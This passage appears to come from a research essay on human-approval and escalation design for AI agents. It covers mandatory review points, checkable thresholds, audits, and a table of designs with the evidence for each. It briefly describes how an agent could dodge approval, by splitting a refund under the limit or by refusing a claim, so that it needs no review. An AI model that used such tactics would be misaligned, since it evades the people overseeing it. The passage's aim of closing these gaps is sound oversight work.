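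*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends requiring human decisions at points defined by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of an action, and relaxing these requirements as agents prove reliable. Relaxing them makes sense if people notice the agents' errors. When people seldom notice errors, a clean record is weak evidence of reliability, so the principal should audit past decisions thoroughly first.

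The software has to stop the action before it happens, since asking for approval after an irreversible step is, in the words of *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), "notification rather than control." The list of mandatory cases should use facts that software can check, such as the size of a payment or the deletion of a file. A rule to escalate anything "risky" would leave the decision to the agent's judgement again, and reviewers may not agree on what "risky" means. When Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer, the pragmatic one called 87 safe and the cautious one 45.

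An agent may still find ways around the list. If refunds above $500 need approval, it could split a $600 refund into two payments, so the software should add up payments on the same order. It could also refuse the claim, which needs no approval, so the shop should require a review of every claim above $500, whether the agent proposes to pay or refuse. These reviews should carry no penalty and not count towards a budget, since the agent has no choice about them and a penalty would only give it a reason to avoid such cases.

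### Matching the design to the fault

Training experiments on AI agents support shared outcomes, free allowances and rewards for useful requests, although most of these experiments used simulated humans or sent questions to the user. The evidence for reported confidence comes from work on abstention. The support for random audits and strict caps on escalation comes from theory, calculation and simulation. Companies already use mandatory approval, but no experiment described here shows how it changes what an agent learns to do in cases that don't need approval.

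| Design | Fault it corrects | Total in the example | Evidence on AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits of 10% | Unseen errors | 800 | None for escalation |
| Charge waived if the reviewer disagrees | Charges set too high; partly unseen errors | 750 | Only for similar rewards, in a robot and in coding agents |
| Strict cap | Congested reviewers | 750 | None; simulation of a tiring reviewer |
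| Free allowance, then a charge | Partly unseen errors | 750 | Household robot that questions its user |
| Shared outcome, with a charge for the reviewer's time | Shirking | 750 | Shared outcome tested with simulated humans; charge for actual time untested |
| Reported confidence, threshold set by the principal | Overconfidence | 750 | Trained for abstention only |
| Mandatory classes | Unpriceable harm; errors that are seldom found | Depends on the harm | In use, but effect on learning untested |
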